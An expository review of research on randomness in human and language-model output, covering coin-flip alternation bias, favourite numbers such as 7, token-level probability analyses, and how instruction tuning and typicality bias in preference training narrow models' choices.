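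Competition can also make people's sequences more random. According to Falk and Konold, people came closer to chance in a game against an opponent who could exploit their habits. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, found weaker signs of this in rock-paper-scissors. Nine people played one another in 108 matches of 300 rounds, producing 216 sequences. A few of these were more complex than the best that people had produced against a random computer opponent, but most were not. If people can do better when an opponent can exploit their habits, their usual sequences are not the most random they can produce.

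A language model need not share people's limits in producing random sequences. Every flip in a short sequence remains in its input, it has no hand or voice to fall into a rhythm, and the software makes a fresh random draw for each token. If the model gave heads and tails equal probability every time, it would write random sequences without having to remember or suppress anything. It could still alternate too often if it had learned the habit from sequences that people wrote, even if their habit came from short memories. It could also have learned from text what people think randomness looks like, which is the source of the bias in both the prototype and diagnosticity accounts.

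## Coin-flip sequences written by language models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested how closely coin flips written by language models resemble fair ones, in a study they posted in 2024 and have since expanded. They used six instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The main prompts were "Flip 20 coins." and "Flip 20 fair coins.", each in a new conversation, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Above 1.5, the replies became too garbled to contain recognisable flips.

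The paper cuts each sequence into overlapping windows of eight flips to compare them with the eight-flip strings that people wrote for Kleinberg and colleagues. A sequence of 20 flips has 13 such windows, although the paper gives 19.

Many replies contained no usable flips. Some models answered that they had no coin, some explained how to run the experiment, and some wrote gibberish at high temperatures. The researchers discarded these replies and asked again. GPT-3.5 gave an unusable reply 40% of the time at temperature 0 and 81% of the time at 1.5, so the results exclude most of its replies at higher temperatures.

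### Heads first, many switches, few runs

The models mostly erred in the same direction as people, but by more:

| Measure | Fair coin | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences that begin with heads | 50% | about 80% | over 94% |
| Switches in eight flips | 3.5 | 3.7 to 4.2 | about 5 |
| Error in forecasting the eighth flip | 0.25 | 0.243 | lower for most models |

When the prompt asked for a single flip, Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 trials at temperatures up to 1. Qwen 2.5 answered heads 81% of the time at temperature 1, close to the human figure.

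Five switches in eight flips is an alternation rate of 71%. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often just alternated between heads and tails. The models wrote too many windows with about four heads, and they almost never wrote three heads in a row. A process that switched 71% of the time but was otherwise random would produce three heads in about 4% of triples, compared with 12.5% for a fair coin. The models therefore seem to have avoided such runs even more than their switching rate would imply.

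Raising the temperature made the sequences less rigid but did not make them fair. GPT-4's token probabilities help explain why. After a single heads, it gave another heads a probability of about 0.1%, which a temperature of 1.5 would raise only to about 1%. Its probabilities were less extreme after some longer histories, such as tails then heads, after which it gave heads a probability of 21%.

To measure how predictable the flips were, the researchers used the first seven flips of each eight-flip window to forecast the last one. They used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops predictors that don't help. The error was 0.149 for Llama 3 and 0.248 for Llama 3.1. You would get an error of 0.149 if you knew that one side had an 82% chance on each flip. Compared with people's flips, Llama 3's were far more predictable and Llama 3.1's were slightly less predictable.

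The comparison with people is rough. The human figure comes from the best possible forecast, while the models' figures come from LASSO, a simpler method that may miss some of the patterns in their flips. But each model's strings came from a single system, while the human strings were pooled from many people. Pooling hides individual habits, so 0.243 may understate how predictable one person is.

### Where the models differ from people

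People are more likely to begin with tails if the instructions mention tails first. Most of the models did not respond in this way. At temperature 1.5, they began with heads this often:

| Model | Heads named first | Tails named first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 | 79% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 47% | 91% |

Only GPT-3.5 shifted clearly in the human direction. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 shifted strongly the other way, as if they favoured the side the prompt mentioned last. These figures come from the temperature at which the models gave the most unusable replies, so small differences mean little. But the prompt's wording had a large effect. Llama 3 began every sequence with heads when the prompt was "Flip 20 fair coins", but began only half of them with heads when the prompt named heads and then tails.

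Llama 3 also favoured an opening of its own, beginning 638 of 655 sequences (97.4%) with heads, tails, heads, heads. A fair coin would produce this opening 6.25% of the time. Llama 3 used it every time at temperatures up to 0.6 and 82% of the time at 1.5. A model that had learned to reproduce the range of sequences people write would vary its openings far more, even though people have favourite openings too. Llama 3.1 splits text into the same tokens but doesn't favour this opening, so Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that the preference came from training, though they could not find its source.

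GPT-3.5 stood out from the other five models. At low temperatures it wrote too many tails, and it sometimes produced runs of five or more. At high temperatures its flips were about as hard to predict as people's. This makes it look the most human-like of the six, but people do not favour tails, and irregular output can have many causes.

### Output format and tokens

Van Koevering and Kleinberg then looked for the cause of the excessive switching, mostly with smaller versions of the open models at temperature 1. They first examined how the flips were divided into tokens. When the prompt asked for letters separated by spaces, each flip was normally a separate token. Without spaces, the model can write two flips at once with a token such as "HH" or "HT".

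| Model | Alternation rate with spaces | Without spaces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.682 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3 | 0.649 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.647 | 0.384 |

Removing the spaces reversed the bias toward switching in both Llama models, which then repeated the previous flip more often than a fair coin would. Spacing should not matter this much if the models had a consistent representation of random flips. GPT-4 still switched too often without spaces, so the bias does not always depend on the letters being separate tokens. The bias also appeared when the models separated the letters with commas or wrote out "Heads" and "Tails".

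The table also complicates the finding that Llama 3.1 was hard to predict. Anyone who knows that a sequence switches 64.7% of the time can forecast it with an error of about 0.228, well below 0.248. Llama 3.1's nearly random result must therefore depend on the prompt or the model version.

The researchers also tested whether tokens that cover several flips explained Llama 3.1's low predictability, but the test leaves the question open. With one prompt, such tokens made up 24.6% of Llama 3.1's output, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3. When the researchers blocked them, the alternation rate barely changed, from 0.624 to 0.640, which they took as evidence that the tokens were not responsible. But they ran this test with a different prompt format, in which Llama 3.1 never used such tokens even when they were allowed, so blocking them could not have had an effect.

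### Memorised sequences and other kinds of randomness

A model might also be reciting sequences from memory. To check, the researchers took sequences that a model had written, cut them after four or ten flips, and asked the same model to continue. A model that had memorised the whole sequence should have reproduced the missing flips. Instead, the new flips matched the old ones about 50% of the time, and no continuation matched exactly. This is good evidence that the models were not reciting whole sequences from memory, though Llama 3's fixed opening shows that a model can repeat a short one.

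The continuations did resemble the missing parts in how often each pair of flips occurred. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemma 2, 0.46 for GPT-4 and 0.20 for GPT-3.5. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suggest that the models infer the statistics of the flips they are given and reproduce them. However, a fixed bias could produce the same result, because a model that always switches too often will write many HT and TH pairs in both versions, whatever the opening.

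They also described the task in eight ways, including as coin flips, odd and even rolls of a die, steps of a random walk and the assignment of patients to treatment or control. All the models switched too often in every version. All eight prompts still asked for the letters H and T separated by spaces, so this test varied the story but not the text the models had to write.

The models switched most when assigning patients, with Llama 3.1 switching 80% of the time. Binary sequences in documents with clinical language switched only 33% of the time, so copying them would have led to less switching. The researchers suspect that descriptions of balanced procedures influenced the models. One such procedure is block randomisation, in which every small group of patients has equal numbers in each arm. However, even blocks of two would give an average switching rate of only about 76% for 20 patients.

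### What the internal probes can show

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Van Koevering and Kleinberg used two methods to find the layers at which the next flip can be predicted from these activations. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the next flip from the activations at a given layer. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer's activations to see which token would be most likely at that point.

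| Model | Lens, first layer | Lens, last layer | Probe, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 18% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3 | 36% | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 | 31% | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 66% | 63% |

The percentages are how often each method gave the right flip. Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that the models encode the information about switching in the first layer but convert it into a choice of token only near the last layer.

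A simpler explanation fits much of this. The first layer mainly represents the token just processed, which is the previous flip, so the lens would tend to return that flip and be wrong whenever the sequence switched. The lens's score of 31% on Gemma 2 would mean that 69% of the flips were switches. A probe could therefore reach 69%, the score it got, by learning to predict the opposite of the last flip. The same reasoning gives about 62% for Llama 3.1, close to the 63% in the table. In the other two models, the probe did about seven points better than this reasoning predicts, so it may have found information beyond the previous flip.

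A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the model's flips changed as well.

### Coin flips in the training data

If models learned to switch too often by copying coin flips from the web, there should be many such flips to copy. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched about 2.1 million documents for sequences of at least ten H's and T's. They found 17:

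| Source | Documents | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 500,000 | 2 |
| Statistics questions on Stack Exchange | 115,000 | 13 |
| Dolma, an open training corpus | 1,000,000 | 2 |

They also counted pairs of the letters H and T in six much larger collections. After an H, the next letter was another H between 62% and 81% of the time. After a T, the two letters were about equally common. A program that wrote flips according to these counts would switch only 27% to 46% of the time, whereas language models switch too often. Michaelov and colleagues found that language models closely follow the frequencies of short sequences early in training, but those frequencies cannot explain this bias in coin flips.

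However, almost none of this text is about coins. Of 2,202 Dolma documents that contained four such letters in a row, about 65% were computer code, and none mentioned coin flips near the letters. A model that can tell a coin-flip request from a program's variable names probably doesn't use these counts when it answers. The 13 sequences from Stack Exchange do seem to show coin flips, and they switch between heads and tails 58% of the time, much like sequences that people invent. This figure is uncertain because the sequences contain only 161 flips in total.

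Models may have seen enough coin-flip sequences to learn from, even though the search found only 17. Dolma had two per million documents, so a billion similar documents would contain about 2,000. The search also seems to have looked only for the letters H and T, in which case it would have missed sequences written as "heads, tails, heads". The collections searched do not include the private examples that developers use for instruction tuning, which could contain answers to requests for coin flips.

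The search results make it unlikely that the bias comes from copying H and T strings directly from web pages. Van Koevering and Kleinberg go further and conclude that it must come from a broader representation of randomness. Models could have learned one from descriptions of chance or from other kinds of sequences that people made up. However, the Llama models' behavior changed when they wrote without spaces, which suggests that any such representation is not very general.

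### From random-looking flips to a fixed pattern

The flips of earlier OpenAI models could change a lot with the context. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate a weighted coin, with the chance of tails ranging from 5% to 95%. They collected 200 sequences of 50 flips for each value, at temperature 1. Both versions of GPT-4 they tested followed the requested percentage closely, but the share of tails varied less from one sequence to the next than it would with a real coin.

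A simple formula reproduced part of this behaviour in text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. It sets the probability of tails on the next flip from the five flips before it:

P(tails) = 2p − share of tails in the last five flips

Here p is the requested probability, and the result cannot go below 0 or above 1. If p is 0.5 and three of the last five flips were tails, the next has a 40% chance of being tails. After five tails in a row, the chance is zero. Bigelow and colleagues based the formula on Hahn and Warren's account of limited human memory. That account doesn't apply to a language model, so the formula describes the output but doesn't explain it. The model also repeated certain strings of up to 20 flips more often than the formula predicts. However, the researchers found thousands of different strings, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them all.

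When told to use a probability of exactly 50%, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models mostly alternated heads and tails, but they did not do this at 49% or 51%. Telling a 49% coin from a fair one with reasonable confidence would take around 10,000 flips, so requests for 49% and 50% should lead to almost identical sequences. The models were evidently responding to the wording as well as to the probability.

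In another experiment, the researchers gave the models the start of a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and gradually made it longer. At first the models continued with random-looking flips. After enough repetitions, one version of GPT-3.5 abruptly gave nearly all its probability to continuing the pattern, while text-davinci-003 changed more gradually. GPT-3.5 also changed its answer abruptly when asked whether such sequences were random.

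Bayes' rule shows why a switch is reasonable. Each flip halves the probability that a fair coin would produce the whole sequence, while a fixed pattern predicts every flip with certainty. Suppose the pattern starts out about a million times less probable than the coin. After 17 flips that fit the pattern, the coin is still about 8 times as probable. After 20 the two are about equally probable, and after 23 the pattern is about 8 times as probable as the coin.

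Bigelow and colleagues argue that the sharp change shows that a model selects one explanation at a time instead of averaging over several. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because averaging can also produce a fairly sudden change. In the example, a perfect average of the two explanations would go from 11% to 89% in favour of the pattern within six flips.

The same process could make a model's own sequences more rigid. If a sequence happens to begin with several switches, the model may treat them as a pattern and continue it.

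### Repeated digits

Digits provide another comparison with people, and here ChatGPT exaggerated one human bias and reversed another. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, asked GPT-3.5 for 10,000 sequences of random digits from 0 to 9. She compared them with an earlier experiment in which 37 people made up digits and said them aloud. The figures are shares of neighbouring pairs:

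| Pair of digits | Random | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same digit twice | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| One step up, such as 4 then 5 | 0.090 | 0.154 | 0.063 |
| One step down, such as 5 then 4 | 0.090 | 0.169 | 0.078 |

A random sequence of 300 digits would contain about 30 immediate repetitions on average. At the rates observed, people would produce about 23 and ChatGPT usually none. People also counted up and down more often than expected by chance, perhaps because counting comes easily when speaking, while ChatGPT did so slightly less often than expected.

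Harrison suggests that the lack of repetitions reflects the model's algorithmic nature more than human thinking. The study can't establish this, because ChatGPT could equally have learned from text that random digits should not repeat or run in order. Either way, it did not simply reproduce the sequences that people make. Its avoidance of repetition also depended on the task, since another version of GPT-3.5 wrote too many runs of tails in the coin-flip study.

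### Tests of models from 2026

No one seems to have repeated the 20-flip test with models released in 2026, but related tests show that the problem persists. In the closest of these, from *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters, each with a probability of one half. Each model made ten choices in a row, reasoning in writing before each one, and could see its earlier choices.

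Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, while Nemotron 3.5 switched in only 41%. The models chose between pairs of letters such as J and F, so excessive switching is not limited to H and T.

These models seem to have switched letters to balance the totals. GPT-6 Luna picked one of the letters 94% of the time without the list of earlier choices, but only 55% of the time with it. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 of 48 expected from fair flips. Kareev's account of people's switching is similar, though it also depends on their short memories.

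A model's answer when asked for a single flip can depend on the language of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a June 2026 benchmark of random choices, reports that several models gave heads and tails almost equally often in one language but nearly always chose the same side in another. This suggests that the models don't apply a single learned idea of how a fair coin behaves across languages.

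In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities behind longer sequences by asking 25 open models for 500 random symbols drawn from a pair such as 0 and 1, or "car" and "sun". For most pairs, the probabilities of the two symbols were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, the model strongly favoured one symbol, so the random draw had little influence.

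Sequences of 0 and 1 passed an average of 74% of a standard set of randomness tests, compared with 46% for the other pairs. Richardeau and colleagues suggest that models do better on these sequences because strings of zeros and ones are common in training data. That would fit the scarcity of coin flips in the corpus search, but they did not test the explanation.

Models' random sequences also differ enough for a program to tell the models apart. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models for 294 random whole numbers between 1 and 355. From one such sequence, their classifier identified the right model 92.7% of the time. These differences don't rule out a common human influence, since the models could share a bias and still differ in other ways. Richardeau and colleagues cite a study that also identified individual people from the random numbers they made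 up.

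## Choosing one random number, and what instruction tuning changes

When a model writes a sequence of coin flips, its earlier flips can influence later ones in ways that balance heads and tails. Asking for a single random number in a new conversation removes this influence. It also allows a close comparison with people, because psychologists have been asking people for single numbers since the early 1970s.

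In *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, Kubovy and Psotka (1976) asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this survey and three earlier ones, 28.4% of people chose 7, nearly three times the share expected by chance. Other groups show the same preference. IFLScience describes a 1972 study in which 533 schoolchildren wrote down a number and a colour, most often 7 and blue, and reports similar results from studies in Kenya and Australia.

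### Why people choose 7

One explanation is cultural: a week has seven days, and many people think of 7 as lucky. Kubovy and Psotka tested whether the number itself was the attraction by changing the question. These figures come from Ansari and from a newsletter by the writer Ian Leslie:

| Request | Answer of interest | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 9 | 7 | 28% |
| A number from 6 to 15 | 7 | 17% |
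| A number from 0 to 9, "like 7" | 7 | 17% |
| A number from 20 to 29 | 27 | 28% |
| A number from 70 to 79 | 77 | 16% |

Each request allowed ten answers, and people always chose 7 or its equivalent more often than the 10% expected by chance. But the preference weakened when the answer became obvious. Fewer people said 7 after hearing the researcher mention it, whereas more should have if 7 were simply the first number to come to mind. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people choose an answer that will look spontaneous.

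They also offered a conjecture about why 7 looks spontaneous. People may rule out 0, 1 and 9 as too near the ends, 5 as the traditional midpoint, the even numbers, and the multiples of 3, which leaves only 7. Between 6 and 15, the same rules leave 7, 11 and 13, which would explain why 7 was less popular there. The rules work less well in the twenties, since 27 is a multiple of 3 and 23 and 29 are not. To arrive at 27, people would have to apply the rules to the last digit alone.

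The cultural explanation may still be partly right. *A short note on number preference* argues that it is compatible with the cognitive explanation, and 17% is well above chance even after a hint that should have discouraged people.

People also seem to avoid round numbers, which Kubovy and Psotka's account does not mention. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, cites an informal survey by a YouTube channel in which about 200,000 people chose a number from 1 to 100. They favoured numbers with a 7 in them, such as 37, 73 and 77, and chose multiples of 10 least. People seem to avoid round numbers only when asked for something random. When Baird and Noma (1975), in *Psychophysical study of numbers*, asked people to produce numbers without asking for random ones, multiples of 10 and 100 were among the most common answers.

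Single choices also differ from repeated ones, so human sequences are a poor baseline for a model that gives one answer. *Not all numbers are equal* (Towse, Loetscher and Brugger, 2014) found that adults prefer small numbers when they produce a series of random numbers from 1 to 10.

### Computing a model's choice without sampling

Most researchers test a model by asking it for a number many times and counting the answers. This works well for small ranges but is imprecise for large ones. A fair generator sampled 100 times would miss, on average, about 37 of the numbers from 1 to 100, so even its results would look uneven.

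Ansari avoided this problem by calculating the probabilities directly, which is possible with open models because anyone can run them and read the probability of every token. The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and N and told the model to reply with only the number. The probability of each answer n is:

P(n) = Σ over spellings of n [product of the token probabilities × P(stop after that spelling)]

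We need the sum because a model may have different tokens for "17" with and without a space in front. We need the probability of stopping because some numbers begin with others. Suppose a model writes 17 as two tokens. It gives "1" a probability of 0.5, and after the "1" it gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and stopping a probability of 0.02. If it stops after "17" 99% of the time, the probability of 17 is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.99, or 0.297. The probability of 1 is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. Without the probability of stopping, 1 would appear to have a probability of 0.5, most of which belongs to longer numbers.

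Ansari then divided each P(n) by the total for all the numbers in the range, which leaves out replies that were not a bare number. To measure how uneven the result was, he used the total variation distance from a uniform distribution:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. It is 0 if they already are. For the range from 1 to 30, its maximum is 0.967, which occurs when a model always gives the same answer.

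To check his calculations, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. He had calculated that its most common answer, 15, would make up 57.9% of valid answers, and it made up 58.7%. This shows that the method worked for that model, but he did not repeat the check on others.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Ansari could compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of 15 models. In every pair, the tuned version was further from uniform. These are some of the results for 1 to 30:

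| Model | Base distance | Tuned distance | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The base version of OLMo-2-7B was close to uniform. Its most likely number had a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a uniform choice. The tuned version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, while its base version gave 17 a slightly lower probability than a uniform choice would.

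The software that draws the tokens contributed little to the distance. A common setting that discards the least likely tokens added only 0.035 in the median case.

The base models were about as biased as people. If 28.4% of people choose 7 and the rest choose evenly among the other nine digits, the distance from uniform is 0.184, and any further preferences would make it larger. The median for base models choosing from 1 to 10 was 0.190, and their most common favourite was also 7. The median for tuned models was 0.736, far beyond anything in the human data. The comparison is approximate because people chose from 0 to 9, but that difference can't explain a gap this large.

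Tuned models agreed on a favourite only when the range was small. Ansari tested most of them with two versions of the prompt, which gives 33 results for each range, and 16 for base models:

| Range | Most common tuned favourite | Most common base favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 (30 of 33) | 3 (13 of 16) |
| 1 to 10 | 7 (28 of 33) | 7 (11 of 16) |
| 1 to 20 | 14 (12 of 33) | 15 (5 of 16) |
| 1 to 30 | 17 (14 of 33) | 17 (6 of 16) |
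| 1 to 100 | 42 (13 of 33) | 50 (4 of 16) |

Tuning shifted different models toward different numbers. For the range from 1 to 30, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 17.8% to 0.04%, while the probability of 15 rose to 99.3%.

### Endpoints and round numbers

Both kinds of model also avoided the ends of the range, but tuned models did so much more strongly. Base models gave 1 and the highest number 0.30 to 0.60 times the probability of an average number in between. In tuned models this ratio was 0.001 or less at every range. Avoiding the ends is also part of Kubovy and Psotka's account of human choices.

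Base models did not avoid round numbers. When choosing from 1 to 100, they gave multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 about 0.92 times the probability expected from a uniform choice, and other multiples of 5 about 1.10 times. In tuned models, these ratios fell to almost zero and 0.16. Ansari concludes that tuning makes models avoid round numbers and strengthens their existing tendency to avoid endpoints.

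The evidence that models avoid round numbers is weaker than these figures suggest. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, any group without that number gets almost none. This count includes nine multiples of 10 from 1 to 100, so a model that settled on a favourite at random would have a 91% chance of missing them and appearing to avoid round numbers. Ansari removed each model's favourite before comparing odd and even numbers to address this problem, but he reports no such check for round numbers. The endpoint result is safer because it holds even for 1 to 5, where the endpoints are two of the five possible answers.

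With the favourite numbers removed, 27 of the 33 results from tuned models for 1 to 100 leaned towards odd numbers, as Kubovy and Psotka's account would predict. The models showed no clear preference for odd numbers in the ranges up to 20 and 30. They hardly avoided midpoints, and for 1 to 5 nearly every model chose the midpoint, 3, most often.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A base model may not treat a request as something to answer, so Ansari gave the base models two worked examples. One asked for an integer between 1 and 7 and was answered with 4, and the other asked for one between 1 and 12 and was answered with 9. The tuned models received the request without examples, in their usual chat format, with "Answer: " already written at the start of the reply.

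The two examples show different answers, which may have made the base models' answers more varied. Neither example answer is an endpoint, which might also partly explain why the base models tended not to choose one. Giving the tuned models the same examples would have shown how much of the gap comes from the prompt. Two examples are unlikely to account for all of a change from 0.135 to 0.966, but they might account for much of a smaller one, such as SmolLM2's.

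There are other reasons for caution:

- None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and eight of the 15 pairs belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not 15 independent tests.
- The four Qwen3 models normally reason before they answer, and Ansari switched this off.
- Nearly all the results come from one English prompt.
- The gemma-3-4b result comes from a single computer. On a second machine, which Ansari used to check most of the smaller models, neither version of this model produced any valid probabilities.

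Reasoning probably does not remove the bias. GPT-6 Luna reasoned before every choice in Foster's test, yet it strongly favoured one letter when it could not see its earlier choices.

### Larger models and other languages

Developers of closed models do not usually reveal all the output probabilities, so researchers have to sample the models' answers. Coronado-Blázquez did this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and four smaller open models. He asked each model for numbers in three ranges, in seven languages and at six temperatures, and repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 75,600 calls.

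The favourites for the small ranges, 3 or 4 for 1 to 5 and usually 7 for 1 to 10, were much like those in Ansari's results. For 1 to 100, they included 37, 47 and 73. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Phi-4 chose 7 about 80% of the time for 1 to 10. In a 2025 test by the consultancy Springboards, which Leslie describes, GPT gave 7 in 92 of 100 answers, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100.

Language made a large difference. At a temperature of 2, Gemini chose 7 this often:

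| Language | Share of answers that were 7 |
|---|---|
| English | 100% |
| Hindi | 92% |
| Russian | 80% |
| French | 57% |
| Spanish | 54% |
| Japanese | 34% |

When asked in Japanese for a random number from 1 to 5, Gemini most often chose 1, an endpoint that the models almost never chose in other languages. Coronado-Blázquez attributes such differences to the text that models learned from in each language, and concludes that the models reproduce human biases. His data cannot establish this, because he tested no base models and had no surveys of Hindi or Japanese speakers to show whether people's preferences differ in the same way.

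He does rule out the explanation that the models just repeat the most common digit. In ordinary text, numbers begin with 1 more often than with any other digit, so such a model would choose 1, but the models nearly always avoided it. They must be responding to the request for a random number, and not only to how common each digit is.

The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote at length about how to choose. It proposed using the digits of π, the date, coin flips or a Python function that it could not run. It sometimes considered about 40 numbers before answering. Its answers were slightly more varied than those of most other models, but still far from random.

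In the one full example that Coronado-Blázquez prints, R1 rejects 10 as too obvious and 42 as possibly too clichéd, then settles on 43. Kubovy and Psotka think people do something similar, though R1 does it in writing. But the text may not show how the model chose, because in many other cases R1 ended its reasoning with one number and answered with another.

A model's number preferences can also affect tasks that don't involve randomness. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) used five tuned models to score how similar two sentences were. They measured each model's preferences by asking it for random numbers, then adjusted its scores to compensate. The average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.65. It rose to 0.72 when the request for a random number came after the scoring instructions, which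 suggests the preferences depend on the task. Most of that gain came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the method hardly helped when the models rated chatbot replies.

### Which stage of tuning has the effect

Ansari compared base models with finished products, so his results cannot show which part of the tuning matters. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, come closer to an answer. They started from one base model, Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compared it with four tuned versions:

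- one trained only on example responses, known as supervised fine-tuning
- one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses
- one that combined these methods with reinforcement learning
- Meta's own instruction-tuned version

Each model gave 1,500 valid answers to a request for an integer from 0 to 10. The base models chose 7 most often, but only by a small margin. All the tuned versions favored 7 more strongly. On a different measure, their distance from uniform was roughly ten times as large as the base models' or more. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the least affected. Meta's version was the most affected and chose 7 most of the time. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

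West and Potts also raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until their probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, and much of the extra randomness produced replies that were not valid numbers.

Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals more even, and some of the larger tuned models then came closer to uniform than their base models, mostly by not repeating numbers. Ten fair draws from 0 to 10 contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and zero for every tuned version.

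Predictable choices can also make a model easier to beat. In rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities, a perfectly random player would break even. In every 100 rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's tuned version of it lost 50 more.

These results support the post-training account of how strong the bias is, but the prior account also has a role because the preference for 7 was present before tuning. They also suggest that training on preferences does more damage than training on examples, although they come from a single base model. In support of this distinction, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data, and cites evidence that preference training reduces variety.

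### Typicality bias

A possible reason is that the people who rate responses like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They propose that the reward a model learns from raters has two main parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r_true is how good the response really is, π_ref is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. The number α measures how much raters favour familiar text. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

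Preference training then looks for a model with a high average reward that has not moved too far from the base model. A setting called β controls how strongly the training penalises movement. The best solution has a known form, in which the base model's probabilities are multiplied by exp(r/β). Substituting the reward above gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

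If all the acceptable answers are equally good, as when someone wants a random number, only the first factor affects the choice. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

For example, suppose a base model has learned the human preference perfectly and gives 7 a probability of 28.4%, with the other nine digits equal. The tuned model would then choose 7 this often:

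| γ | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 28% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 95% |

A modest human preference could therefore become the rates of 90% or more that Springboards found.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of responses that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses, where the two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. With an α of 0.57, γ would be 4 if β were 0.19.

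In four more preference datasets, the preferred response was also the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate scores for correctness. In one of them, GPT-4 chose the preferred responses, so that dataset doesn't directly measure human preferences.

Even the HelpSteer result may have another explanation. Among responses matched for correctness, clear, well-organised writing may still be both more probable and more helpful. Zhang and colleagues also measured α on ordinary responses, and the same value may not apply to a single number. Other researchers blame the training method itself, which can amplify whatever most raters prefer.

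### Whether typicality explains the favourite numbers

The formula fits the results for 1 to 10 well. Base and tuned models usually both favour 7, and tuning strengthens that preference. The formula also fits the endpoints. With a γ of 4, a number that is 0.36 times as likely as an average one before tuning would be about 0.016 times as likely afterwards.

Raising the base model's probabilities to a power γ predicts the tuned model's choices much less well on larger ranges. This operation cannot change the order of the probabilities, so a model's favourite number should stay the same after tuning. In Ansari's results for 1 to 30, it did so in only three of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. The base version of gemma-3-4b gave 5 a probability of 6.0% and 17 a probability of 3.1%. With a γ of 4, the tuned model should have chosen 5 about 15 times as often as 17, but it almost always chose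 17.

The different prompts may explain some of these mismatches. The formula applies when the base and tuned models see the same prompt, and many of the base models' favourite numbers led by so little that a change of wording could have displaced them. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-1.7B, whose base version clearly preferred 17 and whose tuned version almost never chose it.

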